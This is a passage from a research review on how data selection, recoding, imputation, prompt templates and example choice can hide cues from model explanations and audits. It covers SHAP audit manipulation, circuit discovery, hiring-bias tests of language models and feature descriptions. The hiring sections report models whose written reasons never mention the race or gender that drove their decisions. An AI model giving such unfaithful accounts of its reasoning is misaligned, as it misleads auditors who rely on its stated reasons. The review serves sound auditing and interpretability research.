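The auditor has the model's outputs for everyone and could easily spot a crude selection by comparing them with the outputs for the sample. Laberge and colleagues therefore give each record a sampling weight, chosen to minimize the sensitive field's average attribution plus a penalty for moving the distribution of outputs away from the true one. They find that the resulting samples usually pass two standard statistical tests.

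They carried out 46 attacks with samples of 200 records, on neural networks and two kinds of tree-based model. The attacks typically cut the attribution of race in models that predicted reoffending, and of age in models of bank customers, by about 90 per cent. They typically cut the attribution of gender in models of income, and of the share of white residents in models of local crime rates, by about 50 per cent. In one of the income models, gender fell from first to sixth place among the fields ranked by how much of the gap they accounted for. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the selection.

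This is one of the few cases where researchers directly observed data selection hiding a cue in a fixed model. However, the auditor was in a weak position because the company chose the sample and knew which tests it had to pass. This attack would not work on an auditor who could draw the background records at random.

### Recoding age and race

Analysts often replace exact ages with ranges or merge small categories into larger ones. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, show how these choices affect SHAP explanations. They used US census data from Virginia and a tree-based model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000.

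For one person in the data, age was the most important field, with a weight of 0.99. The researchers then grouped ages into 12 equally wide ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. With the same model and explanation method, the weight of age fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth, while the prediction stayed the same.

Suppose a linear model adds 0.1 points per year of age and the average age is 45. Relative to the average, a 30-year-old's age contributes 0.1 × (30 − 45) = −1.5 points. If an analyst replaces every age under 50 with 40, and the average is still about 45, the same person's age contributes about −0.5 points, so the explanation describes someone close to the average age.

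Hwang and colleagues also recoded the whole dataset and trained a new model each time. Age moved by as many as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. Where it had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. These results come from different models, so they do not show that recoding hid anything about the original model.

In further experiments, they searched for age ranges that would make age seem as unimportant as possible. They first describe the model as trained on exact ages and then kept fixed, but later say they trained it on the recoded data, so it is unclear how far these results apply to a fixed model. The search lowered age in the importance ranking, with some loss of accuracy. With only two age ranges, 11 per cent of the explanations for the income model no longer added up to the original prediction.

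Merging categories had a stronger effect and was harder to notice. For a model that predicts who has public health insurance, the researchers put White and Black people in one category and everyone else in another. Explanations cannot show that a model treats two groups differently when both are in the same category. The importance of race fell close to zero, and 98 per cent of the explanations still matched the original predictions.

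But is an explanation of recoded data still an explanation of the original model? Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, gives an exact answer for KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model. If f is the model, q the recoding, x the record and B the background, then

KernelSHAP(f after q, x, B) = KernelSHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

The left side is the explanation an analyst gets by recoding the data on its way into the model. The right side is the explanation of the unchanged model for a different record against a different background. In Patel's data, using three equally wide age ranges changed every age under about 41 to 29.2. The explanation for a 20-year-old was therefore a correct explanation of how the model treats a 29-year-old.

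Patel measured the effect on a random forest trained on US census incomes. Patel kept the model fixed, grouped ages into three, five or ten ranges, and explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people each time. KernelSHAP and LIME both use random sampling, so their results vary a little from run to run. The recoding changed the attribution for age by more than this variation in all six versions with KernelSHAP, but in only two with LIME.

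These changes would rarely have misled an auditor about which fields mattered, because the ranking of fields hardly moved and the top three typically stayed the same. The effect was much milder than in the example from Hwang and colleagues, who picked out one person and used a different model. Ordinary age ranges can distort an explanation for particular people without hiding age from an audit of the whole model. Merging categories is riskier because it can remove the distinction an auditor is looking for.

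Explanation software may also recode the data. By default, LIME's program for tables divides every numerical field into four ranges before fitting its linear model. Patel had to switch this off because it would also have grouped the ages in the comparison that was meant to leave them unchanged.

### Tests that nobody ordered

Most medical records have gaps, because doctors order only the tests they think a patient needs. Many models cannot handle an empty cell, so researchers fill it with a plausible number, often the average of the recorded results. This practice, called imputation, makes a patient who never had the test look like one who had it and got an ordinary result.

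A doctor's decision to order a test can be a strong cue to a patient's health. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, analysed the records of all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year. For 233 of the 272 laboratory tests they studied, having had the test, whatever its result, was associated with whether the patient was alive about three years later, after allowing for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, patients who had the test were more likely to die. For the other 22, which included routine check-up tests such as cholesterol, they were more likely to survive.

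The time of a test also predicted survival. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. survived less often (85.4 per cent) than patients tested at 4 p.m. whose count was abnormally low (93.0 per cent) or abnormally high (91.4 per cent). Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they are worried about a patient. Agniel and colleagues found that timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped.

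Their figures for white blood cell counts let us calculate what imputation would hide. About 34 per cent of patients had this test, and their odds of dying were 1.45 times those of similar patients who did not. In a model of the log-odds, a field that is 1 for tested patients and 0 for the rest would therefore have a weight of ln 1.45, or about 0.37. Its Shapley value would be 0.37 × (1 − 0.34) = 0.24 for a tested patient and 0.37 × (0 − 0.34) = −0.13 for an untested one.

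Now suppose the hospital's software sets this field to 1 whenever it finds a result, and a researcher fills in the missing results before the audit. Every patient then appears to have had the test, so the field's average is 1 and its Shapley value is 0 for everyone, as it was for the ambulance patients. The deployed model would still receive records with gaps and treat tested and untested patients differently.

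If the developers also fill the gaps with the average in training and in use, the model never receives an empty cell, but it may still distinguish patients who had the test from those who didn't. An average such as 7.3142 has more decimal places than a laboratory would report, and a decision tree can learn to single out that exact number. An attribution method would then credit the prediction to the white blood cell count, and a doctor reading the explanation would probably think the model had found something in the patient's blood.

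Agniel and colleagues did not explain a deployed model, so their study shows only that the cue exists in the data. The cue is not always a shortcut, since a doctor's decision to order a test at 4 a.m. reflects knowledge about the patient. But that decision also depends on staffing, opening hours and local habits, so a model that relies on it may fail at a hospital that orders tests differently.

### Résumés without names

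Employers sometimes remove names from job applications to hide applicants' gender and ethnicity from the reader. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether this works when the reader is a language model. They collected 100 job advertisements from Singapore and had a model write one suitable résumé without a name for each. They then added a short section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies.

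The researchers wrote five versions of this section for each of eight groups: men and women of Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian background. One version might mention Mandarin and building computers, another Tamil and classical Indian dance. With a neutral résumé that left the section out, each job had 41 résumés, for a total of 4,100. All the résumés for a job listed the same qualifications and work experience.

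They gave the résumés to 18 language models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and asked them to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. F1 scores ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. To find out which details revealed these traits, the researchers removed details step by step and tested one model, Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives its F1 scores.

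| Details left in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages and activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages only | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

Languages alone revealed ethnicity, while the other details together revealed gender. But the researchers always removed languages last, so the test does not show that deleting them alone would conceal ethnicity. Volunteering at a mosque could well reveal it too.

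Tan and colleagues tested whether the details affected hiring decisions. In one test, a model chose between a résumé with the extra section and the neutral one for the same job. In the other, it scored each résumé from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. The gap between the most and least successful groups averaged 6 to 7 percentage points in both tests. It was slightly larger, at 7.2 points, when the models had to explain their decisions first, though the effect varied by model.

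The models also ranked the eight groups in largely the same order. Chinese men had an average rank of 1.32 in the direct comparisons and 2.25 in the scoring. Indian applicants did worst in the direct comparisons, with average ranks of about 6.6, and Malay women did worst in the scoring, at 6.64.

In the same study, a group reached the top score for only about 30 per cent of jobs on average, whereas a model that ignored the extra section would have given every résumé for a job the same score. This figure is a weaker measure of ethnic or gender bias than the gap between groups, because a résumé can miss the top score by a single point and a model might reward or penalise any extra section, whoever it seems to describe.

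Each model received résumés that differed only in the added section, so the results are direct evidence that fixed models respond to that section. Why they respond is less clear. A robotics club may suggest useful skills, and an employer in Singapore might value Mandarin even if the advertisement does not ask for it. But the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, so job skills are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Because the researchers deliberately chose strong, stereotypical details, the gaps do not measure how much discrimination occurs in real hiring. The study also cannot show how much removing names helps, because no résumé had a name.

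If an employer removes names both during the audit and when using the model, removing them hides nothing about the model. But an auditor might wrongly take the missing names as proof that the model cannot tell who is applying. An auditor might also delete the whole section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to make applicants easier to compare. In this study, that would have made all 41 résumés for a job identical, and all 18 models would have appeared perfectly fair.

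## Fixed templates and simplified prompts for language models

Researchers who study language models often write the inputs themselves instead of cleaning up real ones. To find a circuit, they might fill a prompt template such as "The [noun] from the [noun]" with hundreds of different words. To test for bias in hiring, they might give the model a résumé and a few lines of instructions. These inputs are shorter and more uniform than most inputs a model receives in use. A template can hide a cue by leaving it out, as a crop does, or by repeating it in every prompt.

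### Finding a circuit from two prompts

A circuit search needs a task with a measurable answer, such as subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue a phrase with a verb that matches its subject. In the procedure that Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe, a researcher starts with two prompts that call for different answers. The clean prompt might be "The keys from the cabinets", which needs a plural verb, and the corrupted prompt "The key from the cabinets", which needs a singular one. The researcher then measures how strongly the model favours a plural verb after a prompt x:

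M(x) = P(plural verbs | x) − P(singular verbs | x)

The behaviour the circuit has to explain is the change in M between the two prompts,

Q = M(x₁) − M(x₀)

where x₁ is the clean prompt and x₀ the corrupted one.

Next, the researcher scores every connection, or edge, between the model's components. Wu and colleagues' own method, CEAP, moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps and adds up

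score = Σₖ (∂M/∂a)ₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ)

where a is the activation that the edge carries and k counts the steps. The first factor is how sensitive the output is to the edge, and the second is how much the edge changed during that step. The edges with the largest scores, positive or negative, form the circuit.

To test the circuit, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt again, but holds every edge outside the circuit at the value it had for the corrupted prompt. This gives a Q for the circuit alone, and

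faithfulness = Q(circuit) / Q(model)

If M rises from −0.5 to 0.5 in the full model and from −0.5 to 0.4 in the circuit, the faithfulness is 0.9/1.0 = 0.9. A value of 1 means the circuit reproduces the whole change.

The ratio is unreliable when the model's Q is close to 0. If Q is 0.01 for the model and 0.21 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 21, although the two outputs differ by only 0.2. For one pair of prompts, Wu and colleagues found that faithfulness differed from 1 by 0.27 for a circuit with 31 edges and by about 80 for a larger circuit. They recommend adding up Q over all pairs before dividing, so that pairs with a tiny Q have little effect.

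### Words that both prompts share

Both example prompts contain the word "cabinets". It should not affect the verb, but a model might use the nearest noun as a shortcut. Suppose its preference for a plural verb is

M = 0.2a + 0.5b

where a is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and b is the same for the nearest noun. For "The keys from the cabinets", M is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. For "The key from the cabinets", it is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the model still favours a plural verb, which is wrong. Q is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

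The edge that carries *a* changes by 2 between the prompts, so its score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The edge that carries *b* does not change, so its score is 0.5 × 0 = 0 and the researcher leaves it out of the circuit. The faithfulness test does not reveal the omission, because it holds the missing edge at its value for the corrupted prompt, which is 1, the same value it has on the original prompt. *M* still rises from 0.3 to 0.7, so the faithfulness is 0.4/0.4 = 1, a perfect score for a circuit that lacks the stronger of the model's two cues.

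This is the same cancellation that reduced the ambulance field's Shapley value to 0 when every comparison patient had arrived by ambulance, and it follows from the formulas for any model. One of the agreement templates that Wu and colleagues used has a plural second noun in both prompts, so a circuit found with that template alone could not show whether the model relied on the nearest noun.

A researcher who suspected that the model relied on the nearest noun could easily check by changing that noun instead of the subject. For "The keys from the cabinet", M is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so Q is 1.0 and the edge that carries b gets all of Q. But a template has many fixed words, and researchers are unlikely to write a separate prompt pair for each one.

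In a real network, later layers mix information from the shared words with information from the changed ones. An edge that carries both can get a high score, but the score does not show how much the shared words contributed. Some researchers fill in the missing edges with averages over many prompts instead of values from one corrupted prompt. This doesn't help if the second noun is plural in every prompt, because the average still carries that information.

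### Circuits that change with the template

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 agreement prompts from different templates and found a separate circuit for each one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index,

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

which is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits of 100 edges share 10, they have 190 different edges between them, so J = 10/190, or about 0.05.

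The templates fell into two groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in a second model, Pythia-160M, and in two other tasks. The researchers conclude that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase the same task in endless ways.

They also tested models whose developers had forced most of the weights to zero, which tends to produce smaller circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of non-zero weights fell, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

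A model's accuracy can change along with its circuits. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, addition problems with numbers of one to eight digits and ranked the model's edges by importance for each of the 64 combinations of lengths. The rankings formed about five families, and problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two numbers does not change the sum, but in some cases it changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 per cent. The model tended to do better when the longer number came first, so a study that used only those problems would have described the model only on easier cases. With a looser criterion for similarity, however, all 64 combinations belonged to one family, which suggests that they shared some important components.

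### Different circuits that do the same job

Two circuits with few edges in common may still perform the same computation. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them. A search that removes unimportant edges one at a time can remove either edge, but must then keep the other. Slightly different prompts might change which edge it removes, producing a different circuit even though the model works the same way.

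*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main task, a model received a string of random words followed by the beginning of the same string, and had to produce the next word. The researchers varied how common the words were in the models' training data and extracted 75 circuits.

The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, and so did circuits from repeated searches with equally common words. The researchers ran each circuit on the prompts for the other frequencies. Edges that the search selected for only one frequency generally helped at the others too. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

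To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In six of these networks, removing components confirmed that the rules relied on different ones. The tests correctly found that the circuits for the rules differed in both structure and function.

The study also found that a common way of evaluating circuits overstates their accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the connections the search selected.

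However, Makou and colleagues changed only the words and kept the template fixed, so the circuits that Wu and colleagues found for different templates might still work differently. Wu and colleagues report one exchange of circuits between two templates, using the prompts "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", whose circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.13. With the second prompt's circuit, the preference for the correct verb on the first prompt was 0.26, compared with 0.35 in the full model. In this direction, the circuit preserved much of the preference despite sharing few edges with the first prompt's own circuit.

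In the other direction, the preference changed from 0.12 to −0.22, in favour of the wrong verb. Wu and colleagues say the circuit pushed the output the wrong way, but the preference may have been negative before the circuit had any effect, because the edges outside the circuit had their values from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the opposite verb. They do not report that starting value, so the circuit may have done very little.

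Some differences between the circuits found from different phrasings also come from errors in the circuit search. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that a circuit found from one query may fail to reproduce the model's performance on that query, while circuits found from paraphrases of it succeed.

### A circuit that does better than its model

Testing whether a circuit predicts the model's output on prompts outside its template is more useful than comparing edges. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran this test on a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Earlier researchers had found the circuit using prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They described it as a simple algorithm that finds the names, discards any that appear twice and outputs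 the one that remains.

Nainani and colleagues wrote prompts on which this algorithm should fail. In one version they added "Mary was happy", so both names appeared twice. In another they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appeared three times. The table shows how strongly the outputs favoured "Mary" over "John", measured as a difference in log-probability. Faithfulness here is the circuit's value divided by the model's.

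| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary appears once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit worked surprisingly well on the altered prompts. It still produced the right name, and most of its parts behaved as before. When the researchers searched for new circuits on these prompts, they found all the same components, with 92 and 85 per cent edge overlap with the original.

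The full model favoured "Mary" less strongly each time her name was repeated, but the circuit did not. Someone relying on the circuit would therefore not know that repeating the correct name makes the model less certain. The original template could not reveal this because it contained that name only once. This is direct evidence from a fixed model, although a drop in certainty is a milder problem than a shortcut.

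The researchers traced the difference to the way they had tested the circuit. Some of its components detect repeated names. During the test, averages replaced the signals these components received from every word except the second "John". The circuit therefore always suppressed "John", and the extra mentions of "Mary" could not interfere.

### Prompts that the model gets wrong

Before searching for a circuit, researchers often discard the prompts that the model answers incorrectly. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models close brackets, describes such a filter. Filtering this way makes sense for studying how a model performs a task, because the model did not perform the task on the discarded prompts.

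However, errors are often the best evidence of a shortcut, because they occur when the cue points to the wrong answer. The agreement model above gets "The keys from the cabinets" right and "The key from the cabinets" wrong. If a researcher keeps only the prompts the model answers correctly, the subject and the nearest noun match in number in every remaining prompt. A model that used only the nearest noun would give the same answers on these prompts as one that used only the subject.

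*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well circuits reproduce a model's errors. It tested four circuits for the task with John and Mary, one found by hand and three by automatic methods. The circuits gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong. The circuit found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the model's errors. Since the test allowed only two answers, this circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8 per cent.

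Averages hide a circuit's failure to reproduce the model's errors because the model makes few errors on the task. One of the test sets had 26,000 prompts and 225 errors, so a circuit could reproduce none of the errors and still agree with the model 99.1 per cent of the time.

Including errors in the search only partly helps. In an experiment with one of the automatic methods, giving the errors half of the total weight raised agreement on them from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. The problem also occurs when errors are common. Gemma-2 wrongly answered 38.4 per cent of the science questions in one search set. A circuit with 1 per cent of the model's edges reproduced 80.3 per cent of the model's correct choices on the test questions and 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones.

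Part of the gap arises because the model chose many of its wrong answers by a small margin, so even a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers chosen by equal margins, several gaps on the science questions narrowed, but the gaps for the John and Mary circuits remained.

The researchers found much of what the handmade circuit lacked. They added components at 63 places and tested the larger circuit on new prompts. It reproduced 75.1 per cent of the model's errors, compared with 14.2 per cent before, and agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. In one example, the added components carried information from the surrounding sentence that changed the answer from "Sara" to "Courtney". The handmade circuit lacked these components because the model could do the task without them, but they contributed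 to the model's mistakes.

### Hiring decisions with and without a company description

Simplified prompts can also mislead researchers who examine only a model's outputs. In a typical hiring test, a language model receives two copies of a résumé with different names and pronouns and decides whether to interview each candidate. Earlier studies had found that telling the model not to discriminate removed almost all of the difference in its decisions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether this instruction still worked when the prompt included details an employer might add.

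The study used 111 résumés of information technology workers and tested four anti-bias instructions, one at a time. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another warned emphatically against discriminating for or against any group. A third asked the model to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary job requirements. The longest was several paragraphs about fairness, including a warning that good intentions might lead a model to favour one group.

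The researchers then added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and, in some cases, job locations. Most of these tests used Meta or General Motors. In some prompts, they also told the model that the job had more than 200 applicants and that it should accept only about the top 10 per cent.

The tests covered three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3). In one of the selective tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4 because Claude Sonnet 4 rejected nearly everyone.

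With simple prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was close to zero, and at most about 2 percentage points in the open models. With Meta's description, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points in Mistral and reached 6 to 9 points in the three commercial models. The largest gaps were about 12 points when averaged over the four instructions, and up to 15 for a single instruction.

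Every gap that the added details produced favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but deleting those statements left the gaps about the same size. The effect was also hard to predict. When the commercial models had to give a short reason before deciding, the gap with Meta's description disappeared, but it returned when the researchers told them to be selective.

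This is direct evidence about fixed models, because each one received both kinds of prompt. The simple prompts contained the same cue, names and pronouns, but lacked the context in which the models used it. Suppose a model's score includes the term 3tc, where t depends on the candidate's name and c is 1 if the prompt describes a company and 0 otherwise. In an audit without company descriptions, c is always 0, so changing the name has no effect, however many résumés the auditor tries.

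Part of the increase may reflect how many candidates the models accepted. Mistral accepted 87 per cent of candidates with simple prompts and 40 per cent with realistic ones. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close to the threshold, so a small preference rarely changes a decision. By a rough calculation, if the scores follow a bell curve and a name shifts them by a fixed amount, a shift that produces a gap of 2 points at the higher acceptance rate would produce a gap of less than 4 points at the lower one. That would explain only a small part of Mistral's rise to 11 points.

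### College names and written reasons

Removing the names does not necessarily solve the problem, as Tan and colleagues found with languages and hobbies. Karvonen and Marks tested another indirect cue by adding membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two with mostly White students, Georgetown and Emory. When the prompt included Meta's company description, the open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges.

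A college can also suggest prestige or where a candidate has lived. To limit these effects, the researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing and paired them by city, Howard with Georgetown in Washington and Morehouse with Emory in Atlanta.

The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. The researchers searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They then looked more closely at Claude Sonnet 4, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision depended on the name and pronouns for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender for any of them.

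In one example, the résumé described a long career in military computing. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, the model wrote that the skills were transferable and recommended an interview. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, it cited his lack of experience at modern technology companies and rejected him. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so an auditor would have to compare the two to notice the problem.

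### Reducing the bias with directions from simple prompts

Simple prompts did help Karvonen and Marks to reduce the bias. They used a separate set of short, artificial decision scenarios, such as hiring and credit applications, to find where the open models represented race and gender. They averaged each layer's activations for the two groups, giving r₁ and r₂. They then took the difference between the averages, scaled it by how much each activation normally varies, and set its length to 1. The result is a direction, u, in the model's activations. The midpoint between the groups along this direction is

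b = (r₁·u + r₂·u) / 2

When the model later reads a résumé, the edit changes each activation v to

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

For example, if the two groups average 3 and 1 along u, the edit moves activations at 3 and at 1 to the midpoint, 2, without changing anything at right angles to u. Karvonen and Marks applied this edit for both race and gender, at every word and in every layer.

The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every realistic setting tested, and usually to less than 1. The directions came from simple, artificial scenarios, but the edit still worked on real résumés with company descriptions. The scenarios stated or implied the person's race and gender, which was enough to find the directions, even though simple prompts had not shown how the models would use this information in a realistic setting.

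The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers had not used college names to find the directions. They regard this as their best evidence that the models had inferred race from the colleges.

The edit had some side effects. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral's score fell by only 0.1 percentage points, but the smaller Gemma-3 model's fell by 3.7. That model also accepted 67 per cent of candidates in the realistic setting, up from 54 per cent before the edit. Directions do not always transfer so well. Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work on smaller models in which a similar method removed about half of the bias and generalised poorly to other prompt templates.

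They also looked for early signs of the bias in models that appeared fair on simple prompts. They estimated which sparse autoencoder features most influenced the choice between "yes" and "no". Models with more features related to race or gender among the most influential seemed to show more bias in realistic settings. But they tested few models, and they warn that there were many ways to run the analysis and pick out a pattern. They also could not reliably predict which anti-bias instructions would fail.

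### Hiring tests on other models

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used the same résumé data with seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4. They had a language model propose details that might affect a decision, then changed those details in the résumés. They found shifts of about 3 to 5 percentage points in favour of women and Black candidates, although the models' explanations rarely or never gave gender or race as a reason. They also found such a shift in favour of Spanish speakers.

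These results support the direction of the bias, but the written reasons were sometimes more informative than in the earlier study. In many tests, the models referred to race or gender in more than 30 per cent of the relevant answers, so Arcuschin and colleagues did not count those biases as hidden. Their method sometimes made more obvious changes to a résumé, such as writing "male Director", which may have made the models more likely to mention gender.

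The pattern extends beyond technology jobs. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations and found that the models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

The direction of the bias can change when the model has to answer a different question. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five older or smaller models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each model did this both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 1.0 to 2.8 per cent. Part of the difference arose because the résumés described women with words such as "empathetic" and men with words such as "decisive". When men and women were described in the same words, a male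 name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates in three of the four models tested as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four tested as senior experts. An auditor who asked only about interviews could therefore miss a bias in pay.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) covers 14 models released up to April 2026, including the newest in these studies. Each model received 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White candidates by 2.12 percentage points. The models released since 2024 either favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant difference. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

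Gao and colleagues used the same short prompt throughout, which named the company and the job's location but didn't describe the company's culture or tell the model to be selective. They also turned off GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had also appeared fair on simple prompts, but showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description. GPT-5.4-mini's result may therefore not hold for an employer who uses a longer prompt.

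## Choosing examples for feature descriptions and probes

Just as circuits can change with the prompt template, a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the text that researchers search for examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this dependence in BERT, an early Google language model whose final layer summarises a sentence as 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model. For each neuron they studied, they read the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most.

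The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences were about past events and began with a date. In a collection of online novels, they were about people taking things out of a coat, a pocket or a briefcase. The model was the same each time, so this is direct evidence that the choice of inputs can change the explanation. Someone who had only the Quora questions would probably have concluded that the neuron detects song titles, and would have had no reason to test it on dates.

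Suppose a neuron's activation is 3m + 4d, where m is 1 for a question about a song and d is 1 for a sentence that opens with a date. In a collection of questions, d is almost always 0, so the sentences with the highest activations are almost all about songs, even though the neuron responds more strongly to dates.

Two annotators then judged whether the sentences in each set of ten shared a pattern. They did not know whether a set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 neurons) or sentences picked at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the random sets. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

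Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a particular function. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns to BERT giving similar sentences similar activations. As a result, the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. The four collections also occupy different regions of the activation space, and the furthest sentences in each region have different subjects.

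The researchers also checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, this happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs, but only 7.4 per cent showed such a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. If the trends in those two collections were unrelated, about 6 per cent (0.27 × 0.23) would do so, so few of the trends seem to hold for English in general.

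### From a text collection to a description

A sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so language models now do most of this work. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied a typical procedure. Software runs the model being studied on 10,000 sequences from a text collection, each 32 tokens (words or word fragments) long, and records how strongly a feature activates on each token. It then passes the ten sequences with the strongest activations to a language model called the explainer, which describes in a sentence or two what they have in common.

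A second language model, the scorer, tests the description in one of several ways. In simulation, it uses the description to predict the feature's activation on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. In detection, it uses the description to decide which sequences activate the feature. In fuzzing, it receives sequences with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. For purity, it rates how well each sequence fits the description, and the score measures whether the sequences that fit are also those with the strongest activations.

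A feature can drop out at the start of this procedure if nothing in the collection activates it. Van der Ben and colleagues sampled features of Pythia-160M and found 258 that were active in their sample of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Only 215 were active in the Wikipedia sample, and 190 in all four collections they tried. A feature that responds to a shortcut could therefore never get a description.

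Keeping only the ten strongest sequences also loses information. If a collection contains at least ten sentences that open with dates, the description of the neuron with activation 3m + 4d will not mention songs. Short sequences can cut off earlier text that caused the activation.

### How far scores depend on the procedure

Van der Ben and colleagues kept the features the same and varied four choices separately. They used four text collections: the Pile, C4 (cleaned web pages), Wikipedia and computer code. They drew ten sequences at random from the 100 strongest and repeated the draw to get five samples. They compared two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and had each description reworded three times.

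To measure how consistently a feature scored, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient,

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

where V_between is the variance between different features' scores and V_within is the variance of the same feature's score when the procedure changes. If V_between is 0.03 and V_within is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which the researchers count as good. They count anything below 0.5 as poor. The table gives the results for Pythia-160M, followed by those for Apertus-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

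| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
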